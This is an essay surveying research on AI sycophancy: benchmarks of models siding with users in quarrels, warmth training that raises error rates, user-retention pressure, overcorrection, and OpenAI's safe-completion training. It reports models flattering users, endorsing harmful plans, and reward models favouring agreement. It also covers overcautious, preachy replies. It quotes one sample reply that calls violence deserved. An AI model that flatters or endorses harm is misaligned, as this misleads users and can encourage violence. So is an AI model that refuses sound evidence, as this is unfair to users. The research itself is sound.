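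In one version of a pair, the user has refused to help their mother after she said "you know nothing," and in the other, the user is the mother, asking whether she was wrong to say it. GPT-4o said neither was in the wrong. Gemini sided with the child both times. The average score across 11 models was 48 percent, ranging from 15 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68 percent for Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

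The benchmark also measures three other behaviors: validating the user's emotions, giving vague or hedged advice (indirectness), and accepting the user's framing of a situation without questioning it. All four are based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of "face," the self-image a person tries to maintain around other people. A model can protect a user's face by affirming them or by avoiding any challenge.

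GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to be less sycophantic, did better than GPT-4o on some of these measures and worse on others. Its moral sycophancy score was 22 percent, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4o, and it validated emotions less. But it accepted the user's framing more often on three of the four sets of prompts. On statements that contained a doubtful assumption, for example, its rate was 45 points above chance, compared with 34 for GPT-4o. This matters for revenge because people who ask for help with it tend to assume that it is deserved. The drop in moral sycophancy is only weak evidence for the first view because it comes from comparing two commercial releases.

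An even more important limitation here is that the moral score measures inconsistency, so a model can approve of revenge and still get a perfect score. For example, a model could tell the cheated employee that he is right to make his colleague suffer, and tell the colleague that he was wrong to take the credit. It would not count as sycophantic, because it sided with the employee both times. A model that blames everyone would also get a perfect score. The test measures whether a model sides with the speaker, which is only one of the ways it could come to endorse harm.

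Follow-up work suggests that the behavior also varies with the model and the setting. Wang (2026) audited the benchmark in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* and found reduced moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* describes moral sycophancy as conditional, asymmetric and sensitive to the subject.

Cheng and colleagues also argue that factual and social sycophancy do not go together, because their ranking of models in *ELEPHANT* reverses the one in *SycEval*, a test by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues of whether models give in to rebuttals. Gemini was the least sycophantic model in *ELEPHANT* and the most sycophantic in *SycEval*. However, *SycEval* tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, while *ELEPHANT* tested the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. A comparison of a few models, some of which differed between the tests, cannot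 establish that the two behaviors are unrelated.

### What the tested remedies reduced

Experiments that change a model and then measure several behaviors are more informative. In *Social Sycophancy*, the first version of the benchmark paper, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried prompts and fine-tuning on eight models and concluded that emotional validation and indirect language were easier to reduce than moral endorsement or acceptance of the user's framing. The first two are largely matters of wording, while reducing the other two requires the model to reason about the situation.

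Their most effective prompt was a request for direct advice, even if critical. With it, GPT-4o cleared 41 percent of the writers whom the forum had blamed, down from 52 percent, and its overall accuracy rose slightly. Llama 4 Scout became harsher with everyone but no better at telling who was in the wrong. It cleared 8 percent of the writers whom the forum had blamed, down from 34 percent, but blamed 77 percent of those whom the forum had cleared, up from 38 percent.

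The 2026 version tested stronger methods, including Inference-Time Intervention and direct preference optimization (DPO). Inference-Time Intervention shifts a model's activations toward a pattern associated with true answers, and earlier work had shown that it reduces factual sycophancy. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The table gives two of the results. The first two score columns show percentage points above the human rate on advice requests, the third shows points above chance on statements with doubtful assumptions, and the last shows the moral sycophancy score.

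| Model | Emotional validation | Indirectness | Accepting the framing | Siding with both parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, ordinary | 56 | 73 | 31 | 67 |
| Llama 70B, tuned for truthfulness | 18 | 55 | 40 | 62 |
| Llama 8B, ordinary | 59 | 73 | 32 | 68 |
| Llama 8B, trained against indirectness | 6 | −4 | 29 | 75 |

The truthfulness result is close to a direct test of the second view. A change aimed at factual accuracy made the large model much less emotionally validating, but the model still told both sides of a quarrel that they were not at fault almost as often as before. It also questioned users' assumptions less. In the small model, the same method barely reduced emotional validation.

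Training against indirectness had an even more uneven effect. The small model stopped hedging and offered far less emotional validation, but its moral sycophancy rose by seven points, possibly because a model trained to give firm answers also gives firmer approval. Someone who read only the small model's advice would probably have thought it had become less sycophantic.

Other DPO runs are less informative. Training against emotional validation also reduced indirectness, from 73 to 36 points above the human rate, so some improvements do spread to other behaviors. Training against acceptance of the user's framing had little effect even on how often the model accepted it. After either kind of training, the model failed to give a clear verdict on most of the conflicts, which makes its moral score unusable.

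Training on moral questions improved moral judgment most clearly. The researchers trained four versions of the model on everyday dilemmas, each to favor one value: honesty, responsibility, self-expression or trust. All four versions showed less moral sycophancy, and training to favor responsibility reduced it to 23 percent. The method allowed only yes-or-no answers, so it is unclear how well the gain would hold in open conversation.

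### Separate directions inside the model

If endorsing an opinion and accepting a false fact are different behaviors, a model might represent them differently. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement in several models. Each behavior had its own direction in the models' activations, and the researchers could strengthen or suppress any one without affecting the others. In principle, a developer could train away the praise without changing the agreement.

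In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) made a comparison closer to the present question, between two kinds of sycophancy. They collected replies in which a model corrected a false claim and then gave in to it, and replies in which it stayed neutral and then adopted the user's opinion. They computed a steering vector for each kind, much as Yang and colleagues had done.

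Results were opposite in the two models. In Gemma 3 12B, the factual and opinion vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity was −0.11. Steering Llama with the opinion vector changed how often it adopted opinions by 59 percentage points, compared with only 19 for the factual vector. A classifier trained to detect factual sycophancy in Llama's activations did little better than chance on opinions, while the equivalent classifier for Gemma worked well.

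So the two behaviors may be separate in some models but not in others, and a remedy for one could also reduce the other in one developer's system but not in another's. The researchers warn that subtle differences between their two sets of conversations may have affected the results. Adopting a user's strongly held opinion is also milder than endorsing a plan to hurt someone.

### How models revise a moral judgment

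Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, argue that giving in on moral questions has several parts. They presented eight models with 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm, and asked them to answer on a seven-point scale. They estimated the probability of each answer before and after applying pressure.

In the first of three experiments, the researchers added an argument for a position at a chosen distance from the model's own. Most models moved readily toward a position one or two steps away and much less toward a distant one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted a position four or more steps away in 157 attempts. The researchers use the term "acceptance window" for the range within which a model gives way.

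The second experiment gave each model a position it had not chosen and varied the position's supposed source. GPT-4o adopted the position in 91 percent of cases when the prompt presented it as the model's own earlier answer, 44 percent when it supposedly came from the user, and 17 percent when it supposedly came from another AI. The effect of the source was much weaker in newer models. In the third experiment, the more capable models held their position against a majority of other AI agents, and some changed it only when all the other agents disagreed.

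Wang and Koch predict that fine-tuning against sycophancy should weaken the effect of a position's source on moral judgment without necessarily widening the acceptance window, but they have not tested this. Their newer models combine a weaker source effect with a wider window, which suggests that the two can change independently, but those models are also more capable.

The account implies that a model's response to a revenge plan depends heavily on its initial position on retaliation. If it is firmly opposed, it should reject an argument for serious harm, whoever makes it. A model that already considers some retaliation fair could still be persuaded to accept slightly more. Training a model to give less weight to who is speaking would not change its initial position.

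The paper also claims, on thin evidence, that the distance effect is specific to moral judgment. The researchers repeated the experiment with four models on only 17 factual items, and distance had no significant effect for three of the models. They had kept only items on which the models already leaned toward the correct answer, so the models may have kept their answers because they were confident about the facts.

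### Partial independence and partial carry-over

Defenders of the first view can accept most of this evidence. Two partly independent behaviors can still improve together to some degree. When researchers steer one behavior without affecting another, they show that a precise intervention can separate the two. Ordinary training is less precise. It changes many weights at once and may unintentionally alter related behaviors.

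How much training against one behavior also reduces another could depend heavily on the model. Suppose training shifts a model's activations by a fixed amount against the direction for one behavior, and the direction for a second behavior has cosine similarity c to the first. The shift against the second direction is then c times as large. With the similarity that Baez and colleagues found in Gemma, it would be 84 percent as large. With the value for Llama, the activations would move 11 percent as far, but toward the second behavior instead of away from it. Real training is not a single shift in a single layer, so these numbers only illustrate the range of possible outcomes.

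There is some direct evidence of carry-over, such as O'Brien and colleagues' result on quarrels between friends. *ELEPHANT* found spillover from emotional validation to indirectness. Stanford Report says that telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical, which would make sense if a general readiness to object affects many kinds of reply. Anthropic's guidance study also found improvement beyond relationship advice.

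Tuning for truthfulness lowered the large Llama model's moral sycophancy only from 67 to 62 percent, and that drop may have been carry-over. The evidence therefore counts against relying on factual training alone, but it does not show that such training can never help.

None of these intervention studies measured endorsement of revenge. A study that did would need true grievances, because if the grievance were false, a model could oppose the revenge plan just by correcting the facts.

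## The view that warmth and user retention work against any fix

According to the third view, if a developer trains its chatbot to stop endorsing revenge, the improvement won't last. Users like warm, agreeable chatbots, so a company that is losing users to a rival has a reason to make its chatbot warmer again. If warmth also makes a model more agreeable, the company will undo part of the fix, perhaps unintentionally.

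A careful experiment supports the link between warmth and agreement. The evidence that agreeable chatbots keep more users is much weaker and comes mainly from one internal test at OpenAI.

### Choosing releases by how often users return

Even if a developer stops rewarding a model for users' ratings, users' preferences still affect which version the company releases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT. HH, the flattering version, had done well on this measure in the A/B test.

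Choosing versions by return rate can increase sycophancy even if nothing in the training rewards it, because a weak preference among users can add up over several releases. As an invented example, suppose engineers build five candidates that vary randomly in sycophancy, and sycophancy has a correlation of 0.3 with the return rate. If both follow a bell curve, the candidate with the best return rate will on average have a return rate 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Its expected sycophancy will be 0.3 × 1.16, or about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. If each release builds on the last and the candidates keep varying as much, six releases add about 2.1 standard deviations.

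A launch test that rejects sycophantic candidates would limit this drift, but only for the behaviors it measures, which might not include moral endorsement.

Competition makes return rates matter more. Fortune (2026), citing data from the market research firm Apptopia, reported that one in five users of AI apps now uses several of them, so many people already have an alternative. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" inside OpenAI. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

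Companies can also compete on things other than warmth. When Altman declared a "code red" that December, Fortune (2025) described the competition as one over technical capabilities and business customers. A business buying a coding assistant has little reason to want flattery.

### What training for warmth does to a model

Pressure to restore warmth would be harmless if developers could make models warmer without changing anything else. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether they can in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in April 2026. They trained five models to be warmer: Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o.

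The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used training data from 1,617 conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and donated to a public collection. The sample was balanced across factual questions, advice, creative and technical work, refusals and other requests. GPT-4o was instructed to rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with caring language, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, while keeping every factual detail the same. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with the original after two passes through the data.

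Researchers tested the models on questions with known answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent, and warmth training raised those rates on every test.

| Test | Questions | Average rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 125 | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 500 | 4.9 |

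The researchers put the average rise at 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tests. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), in a summary with the same title, gives an example of the errors. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm model might call it fascinating that coughing can sometimes provide relief.

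The researchers also added personal remarks and mistaken beliefs to the questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. They were about 40 percent more likely to affirm a false belief. The gap in errors between warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed deference toward the model. A user planning revenge is more likely to be angry, and anger made no significant difference to the gap.

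Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples, so for comparison the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. Across all conditions, the cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of cases. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect of warmth training only to 6.99 points. Instructing an ordinary model to be warm, without any fine-tuning, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

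None of the four tests involved a user's harmful plan. In a separate check, warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates, which is reassuring only about practical assistance. Ibrahim and colleagues mention early evidence that warm models giving personal advice more often affirm users when they shouldn't, which is closer to moral endorsement.

The training examples were meant to express sympathy without changing the facts, yet the models accepted more false claims after training. Learning to validate emotions seems to have made them more sycophantic about facts. This supports the third view, and also the first view's idea that different kinds of agreeableness are connected. However, the researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals, so some of the others may have softened a fact along with the tone. They also note that commercial developers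 may use more sophisticated training, which could avoid the problem.

### What users say they want and what they do

People say they prefer chatbots that take their side. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. But they said this just after a single conversation, and it might not predict whether they would still use the model a month later.

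The HH test is better evidence because it recorded whether people returned. It compared versions that different users had at the same time, so news and holidays could not explain the result. However, OpenAI has not published the size of the difference. The versions also differed in more than flattery, since engineers had worked on science, coding and intuition as well. The test therefore shows that OpenAI's users returned more often to a sycophantic version, but not that they returned because of the sycophancy.

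Use of ChatGPT weakened around the time OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less warm GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Apptopia's *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?*, Americans' average time in the app fell from 28 minutes a day on July 30 to 20.5 minutes by late October. Among Generation Z users, it fell from 31 minutes to 18. Apptopia also found that the number of daily users worldwide stopped growing in early September and then fell slightly.

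These figures fit the third view, but they don't establish it. The company's title refers to Nano Banana, a Google image tool that became popular in September, and ChatGPT's users were also spending more time on Perplexity, an AI search service. People might also spend fewer minutes in an app because they get answers sooner. Time in the app fell by about a quarter, but the number of daily users hardly changed.

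Fortune reported that Claude's users spent an average of 34.7 minutes a day in the app in January 2026, more than users of any rival app, though Claude had fewer users. An earlier Claude model had tied for the lowest moral sycophancy score in *ELEPHANT*. Claude's users may do longer tasks, but their engagement is hard to reconcile with the idea that people will not stay with a chatbot that sometimes disagrees with them.

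Online protest is the most visible evidence and probably the least reliable. When OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, at the launch of GPT-5, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. Within days, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13 because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated this at about 100,000 people and described thousands of messages about GPT-4o arriving during a podcast interview with Altman.

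The 0.1 percent figure understates how many people liked GPT-4o, since users on the free plan could not choose it and everyone else had to select it. The protests make that feeling seem more common than it was, because a small group can be loud for a long time. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that supporters were still campaigning in October 2026, when one of them proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights as an archive.

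Protesters have not consistently asked for more agreement, either. In April 2025, OpenAI's most vocal users mocked HH for flattering them, although people in the A/B test had preferred it. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users objected to the model's retirement in November 2026 and called its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. People seem to dislike losing a model they are used to. OpenAI says that GPT-4o's supporters wanted its warmth, but also more time to move their creative work to another model.

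### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI responded to these users in October 2025, when Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's supporters directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It improved the models' personality and let users choose a "Friendly" style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm.

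Later changes went in both directions, as OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record:

- January 22, 2026: a new system prompt made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default.
- February 10: an update made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone."
- March 3: GPT-5.3 Instant gave fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends, in response to user feedback.
- March 16: another update cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…"

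The January change resembles the warmth instructions that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, so it might have increased agreement with false beliefs. The February change may have reversed some of that increase. A company interested only in keeping people in the app would probably have kept the teasers. But OpenAI's notes don't include rates of sycophancy or moral endorsement before and after these changes. They show only that its chatbot's manner keeps changing, which would make any reduction in endorsement that depended on a cooler tone unstable.

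### When a model learns to resist too much

Some complaints about less agreeable chatbots are justified. When OpenAI announced that it was retiring GPT-4o, it also promised to fix "overly cautious or preachy responses." Training a model to resist its users can also make it worse at accepting true things they tell it.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured this with conversations of two turns. In the first turn, the model answers a question without any hint. In the second, it receives one of two kinds of feedback. One is pressure without evidence, in which the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. The other is a reference note that supports the right answer. The researchers then calculate two rates:

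- unsupported yielding = right answers abandoned under pressure ÷ all answers that were right at first
- rational updating = wrong answers corrected after evidence ÷ all answers that were wrong at first

A good model has a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. A variation presents the same note as the user's own opinion, to check whether the model accepts good evidence as readily from a user.

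Ma and colleagues tested four small open models on four sets of questions. Before further training, Llama 3.1 8B yielded to pressure in 70.5 percent of cases on average, and Qwen3 8B in 17.1 percent. They then used DPO to train each model to keep its correct answers under pressure. In a separate run, they trained each model jointly to resist pressure and accept evidence. The table shows changes in percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B on three of the question sets.

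| Questions | Training | Yielding to pressure | Updating on a note | Updating on the user's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Fact-checking | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Numerical reasoning | Resist pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| Numerical reasoning | Joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |
| Little-known facts | Resist pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
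| Little-known facts | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

Training a model to resist pressure often makes it accept fewer good corrections, but it doesn't have to. On the fact-checking questions, this training reduced the model's acceptance of good corrections by more percentage points than its acceptance of bad ones. Joint training avoided the loss of good corrections and kept most of the resistance to bad ones. On little-known facts, training against pressure caused no such loss, even without joint training.

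Results for the other models were just as uneven. For both Llama models and Gemma 3 4B, training against pressure reduced at least one kind of updating on three of the four question sets, though sometimes by only a point or two. Qwen3 already resisted pressure well, and the training made it yield more on all four sets. Joint training failed to improve both behaviors together in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

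The two behaviors seem to share internal mechanisms. Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons most involved in each behavior on one set of questions, and the two groups had 32 to 45 neurons in common, depending on the model. The activation directions for the two behaviors had a typical cosine similarity of about 0.6. Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in frontier models when they used only system prompts that warned against sycophancy. The more a prompt reduced a model's deference to the user, the more it tended to reduce the model's acceptance of reliable sources, with a correlation of 0.87.

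When the grievance is real, the analogous mistake would be to treat proof as if it were only pressure to agree. Suppose the employee whose colleague took the credit produces dated drafts and emails showing that the work was his. The model should now accept that the colleague took the credit, but an overcorrected model would keep suggesting that the employee had misunderstood or that there must be another side to the story. The emails have no bearing on whether the colleague deserves to suffer, so the model should hold its position on that question however often the employee insists.

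A model that wrongly dismisses the employee's evidence is unfair to the employee and probably less able to prevent the revenge, because the employee then has little reason to listen when the same chatbot recommends a formal complaint instead. The risk may be greatest when the user is the only source, as people with grievances often are. All four models in the study corrected fewer wrong answers on average when the note appeared as the user's own opinion. Gemma's rate fell from 59.8 to 44.7 percent. But these were factual questions with reliable evidence, so it is uncertain how far the effect extends to personal quarrels.

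Overcorrection also strengthens the case that fixes are unstable, because it gives users a legitimate complaint and the developer a good reason to relax the correction. If the developer doesn't measure moral endorsement separately, it may bring back approval of revenge while trying to get the model to give users a fair hearing again.

### Whether a model can be warm and still disapprove

The main reply to the third view is that users want warmth, which doesn't require endorsement. OpenAI adopted a related aim when it updated its guidelines for model behavior in October 2025. According to OpenAI, the new guidance for conversations involving distress or delusions is to acknowledge feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas.

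*The Social Sycophancy Scale* offers some support for this reply. Across three studies, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behavior. The resulting questionnaire has eight items and three facets. The table shows how each facet correlated with readers' other impressions in the second and third studies.

| Facet | Example item ("A" is the user) | Perceived empathy | Trust | Intention to use |
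|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | 0.34, 0.34 | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | "Showed excessive flattery" | 0.09, −0.06 | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.18, −0.23 |
| Excitement | "Appeared excited to engage with A" | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.32 |

Uncritical agreement, the facet of sycophancy closest to moral endorsement, barely affected whether readers wanted to use the chatbot. If this holds for ordinary users, a developer could remove uncritical agreement, keep the enthusiasm and lose few users.

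The researchers also instructed one chatbot to flatter and agree with the user and another to challenge the user, and the two differed more on some facets than on others. In the second study, the challenging chatbot scored much lower on uncritical agreement (2.70 out of 5, compared with 4.46) but only slightly lower on excitement (3.51, compared with 3.93). So a model can disagree with someone and still seem glad to be talking to them. Empathy may be harder to preserve, because readers tended to see the more agreeable chatbots as more empathetic.

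These readers were judging other people's conversations. Participants in the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues discussed their own conflicts, and they did prefer the chatbot that took their side. Uncritical agreement may put off an onlooker but relieve the person in the quarrel. That person's reaction matters more for retention, since they decide whether to open the app again.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they leave open whether either method would preserve both qualities. Removing warmth achieved little by itself in their cold models, since two of the three had error rates close to the original's. A developer that made its chatbot colder could therefore annoy its users while barely improving accuracy.

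In *ELEPHANT*, training the small Llama model against indirectness reduced emotional validation while moral sycophancy rose, which separated warmth from endorsement in the wrong direction. Cheng and colleagues came closer to warmth without endorsement in their *Science* experiments, where some replies warmly told people they were in the wrong. The researchers produced those replies deliberately for a few chosen conflicts, but a commercial model would have to produce them without being asked, for users who may hope to hear the opposite.

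## Refusing outright or answering safely when a user voices a violent grievance

A developer that wants a chatbot to oppose violence without driving the user away must first decide how the chatbot should reply. If less agreeable models also endorse fewer harmful plans, the developer can train for candor in general and leave violent messages to its existing safety training. If preventing moral endorsement takes separate training, someone must specify what a good reply to a violent grievance contains so that graders can reward it. If training for warmth tends to make models agreeable again, the safest training target may be a hard refusal, which declines the request and offers little else.

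OpenAI moved away from hard refusals when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its replacement method was designed for requests for information and is less suited to requests for approval.

### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the older method, refusal training, as one in which the model judges from the prompt whether a request is harmful, then either complies in full or declines. This makes its behavior depend heavily on how the user seems to be asking. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered one version of a technical question but refused another that asked for the same information. OpenAI's summary for general readers, also titled *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, calls such questions dual-use because the same answer could serve a harmless or harmful purpose.

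Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. It begins with fine-tuning on examples. Each prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing, that has a written safety policy. OpenAI gives a reasoning model the prompt together with the policy, records its reasoning and answer, and discards any answer that a judge model considers unsafe. The model in training then sees the prompt without the policy and learns to produce the same reasoning and answer. It learns to choose among three kinds of reply:

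- a direct answer, when the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail, when the policy restricts a subject but doesn't ban it
- a refusal with redirection, which declines courteously, gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives

Reinforcement learning follows. Two reward models each give a reply a score between 0 and 1. The safety score s is 1 if the reply follows the policy completely, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and somewhere in between for a mild or borderline violation. The helpfulness score h is high if the reply does what the user asked, or if it supports the user's well-being and underlying goals in another way, such as by offering a good alternative or a well-reasoned refusal. The final reward is the product:

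r = h × s

When the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, a dangerous reply that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety receives a reward of only 0.09. A bare refusal also receives a low reward because it is safe but unhelpful. A reply that leaves out the dangerous part and offers something useful might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and so receive 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model toward the most helpful reply that the policy allows.

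The policy is stricter about explicit threats. If a user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should "disengage and provide a courteous refusal," even if the policy would normally allow the information. An employee who says he is going to hurt a colleague should therefore not get a partial answer to his question. The practical choice is whether to add anything to the refusal.

### What the comparison with refusal training found

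Yuan and colleagues compared the methods in two ways. In a controlled experiment, they trained two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, though those models differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. A reasoning model classified the user's intent, marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe replies from 1 to 4.

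| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled experiment | Helpfulness, controlled experiment | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Smaller gain |
| Dual-use | Better | Small gain | 9 points better |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points better |

A user with a violent plan belongs in the malicious row, where the benefit is least certain. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made replies to malicious prompts more helpful but no safer, and it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity. Much of GPT-5 Thinking's 10-point lead may therefore come from its other improvements. Some of the helpfulness gain also comes from the rating scale, which scores a bare refusal lowest and a reply that adds safety advice higher.

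When the new models gave unsafe replies, those replies were usually less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent.

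About two-thirds of the 9,000 prompts concerned illicit activity. The rest involved hate and harassment, sexual content, or sensitive information. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how often either kind of model approved of a user's plans.

### When the harmful part is approval

Developers can usually specify what a safe reply to a dangerous question should leave out. OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing prohibits "meaningful facilitation," meaning a reply that would make the harmful act materially easier. This includes step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for what to do. Telling a user that his colleague deserves to suffer does not fall into any of these categories.

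Approval arguably also makes an act easier. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people felt more justified and were less willing to make amends when a chatbot endorsed their conduct. But a grader looking for the kinds of help on OpenAI's list would probably not flag the approval.

The difference shows up if the employee whose colleague took credit for his work now threatens violence: "I'm going to hurt him, and he has it coming. Help me plan it." A model could give any of these replies:

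- **Hard refusal:** "I can't help with that."
- **Poor safe completion:** "I can't help you plan this. But he betrayed you, and after what he did, nobody could blame you for wanting to make him pay. He brought this on himself."
- **Good safe completion:** "I can see why you're furious. If he took credit for your work, that was wrong. Hurting him would be wrong too, and I won't help with it. Are you close to doing something right now? If you are, get away from him and call emergency services or someone you trust. If not, I can help you put together a record of your work to take to your manager."

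The poor safe completion withholds every detail of a plan but still tells the user that violence would be deserved. The hard refusal doesn't endorse the violence, but it doesn't oppose it either, because "I can't" might just refer to a company rule. Only the last reply tells the user that the plan is wrong, and it also suggests another way to address a complaint that may be justified.

The graders determine which of these replies the training favors. The scores below are invented. The narrow policy prohibits only practical help with violence, while the broad policy also prohibits approving of it.

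| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s), narrow policy | Reward | Safety (s), broad policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Poor safe completion | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Good safe completion | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

Under the narrow policy, the model learns to take the user's side because the helpfulness grader scores that reply slightly higher. A better grader would score the good reply higher, since helpfulness is supposed to include the user's well-being. But Shapira and colleagues found that reward models sometimes give agreement a higher score on factual questions.

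A mild penalty might not be enough. With these scores, the poor reply ranks lower only if its safety score is below 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. A developer who treated approval of violence as a small lapse in tone and gave it a safety score of 0.9 would still be rewarding it.

OpenAI's published examples show that safe-completion training can teach a model to express disapproval. In one, a user asks about shoplifting, and the model declines, points out that stealing is unethical and illegal, and suggests saving up for the item. But that user has no grievance, so the model can disapprove of the theft without addressing anger.

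### How OpenAI's targets came to include harm to others

OpenAI worked out how its models should talk to people at risk of suicide well before it did the same for people who might hurt someone else. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, August 2025) says that ChatGPT had been trained since early 2023 to acknowledge the feelings of users who wanted to harm themselves and steer them toward help. For users planning to harm others, it describes human review and possible account bans, but not how the chatbot should speak to them. It lists sycophancy and mental health emergencies as separate areas of work.

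OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes the next update, which targeted emotional reliance on AI, self-harm and suicide, and severe mental health symptoms such as psychosis and mania. More than 170 clinicians contributed, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the models' answers. Automated graders checked how often GPT-5 behaved as intended in more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each of the three areas.

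| Target | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail them, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Clinicians found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

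The first row of the table shows that the earlier GPT-5 gave the intended reply in barely a quarter of the hard mental health conversations, even though it was already less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Training directly on those problems made a very large difference. This fits the view that related behaviors need their own training, though the intended replies also had to do things unrelated to sycophancy, such as directing people to professional care. OpenAI had reported in August that GPT-5 gave at least 25 percent fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, so anti-sycophancy training may also have helped somewhat.

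OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) said the company trained its models to refuse to give instructions, tactics or planning help for violence, while allowing neutral discussion of the subject. It mentioned de-escalation only for users in distress or at risk of self-harm, not for those who might harm others. For users planning violence, it described bans and, if the danger was imminent and credible, referral to the police.

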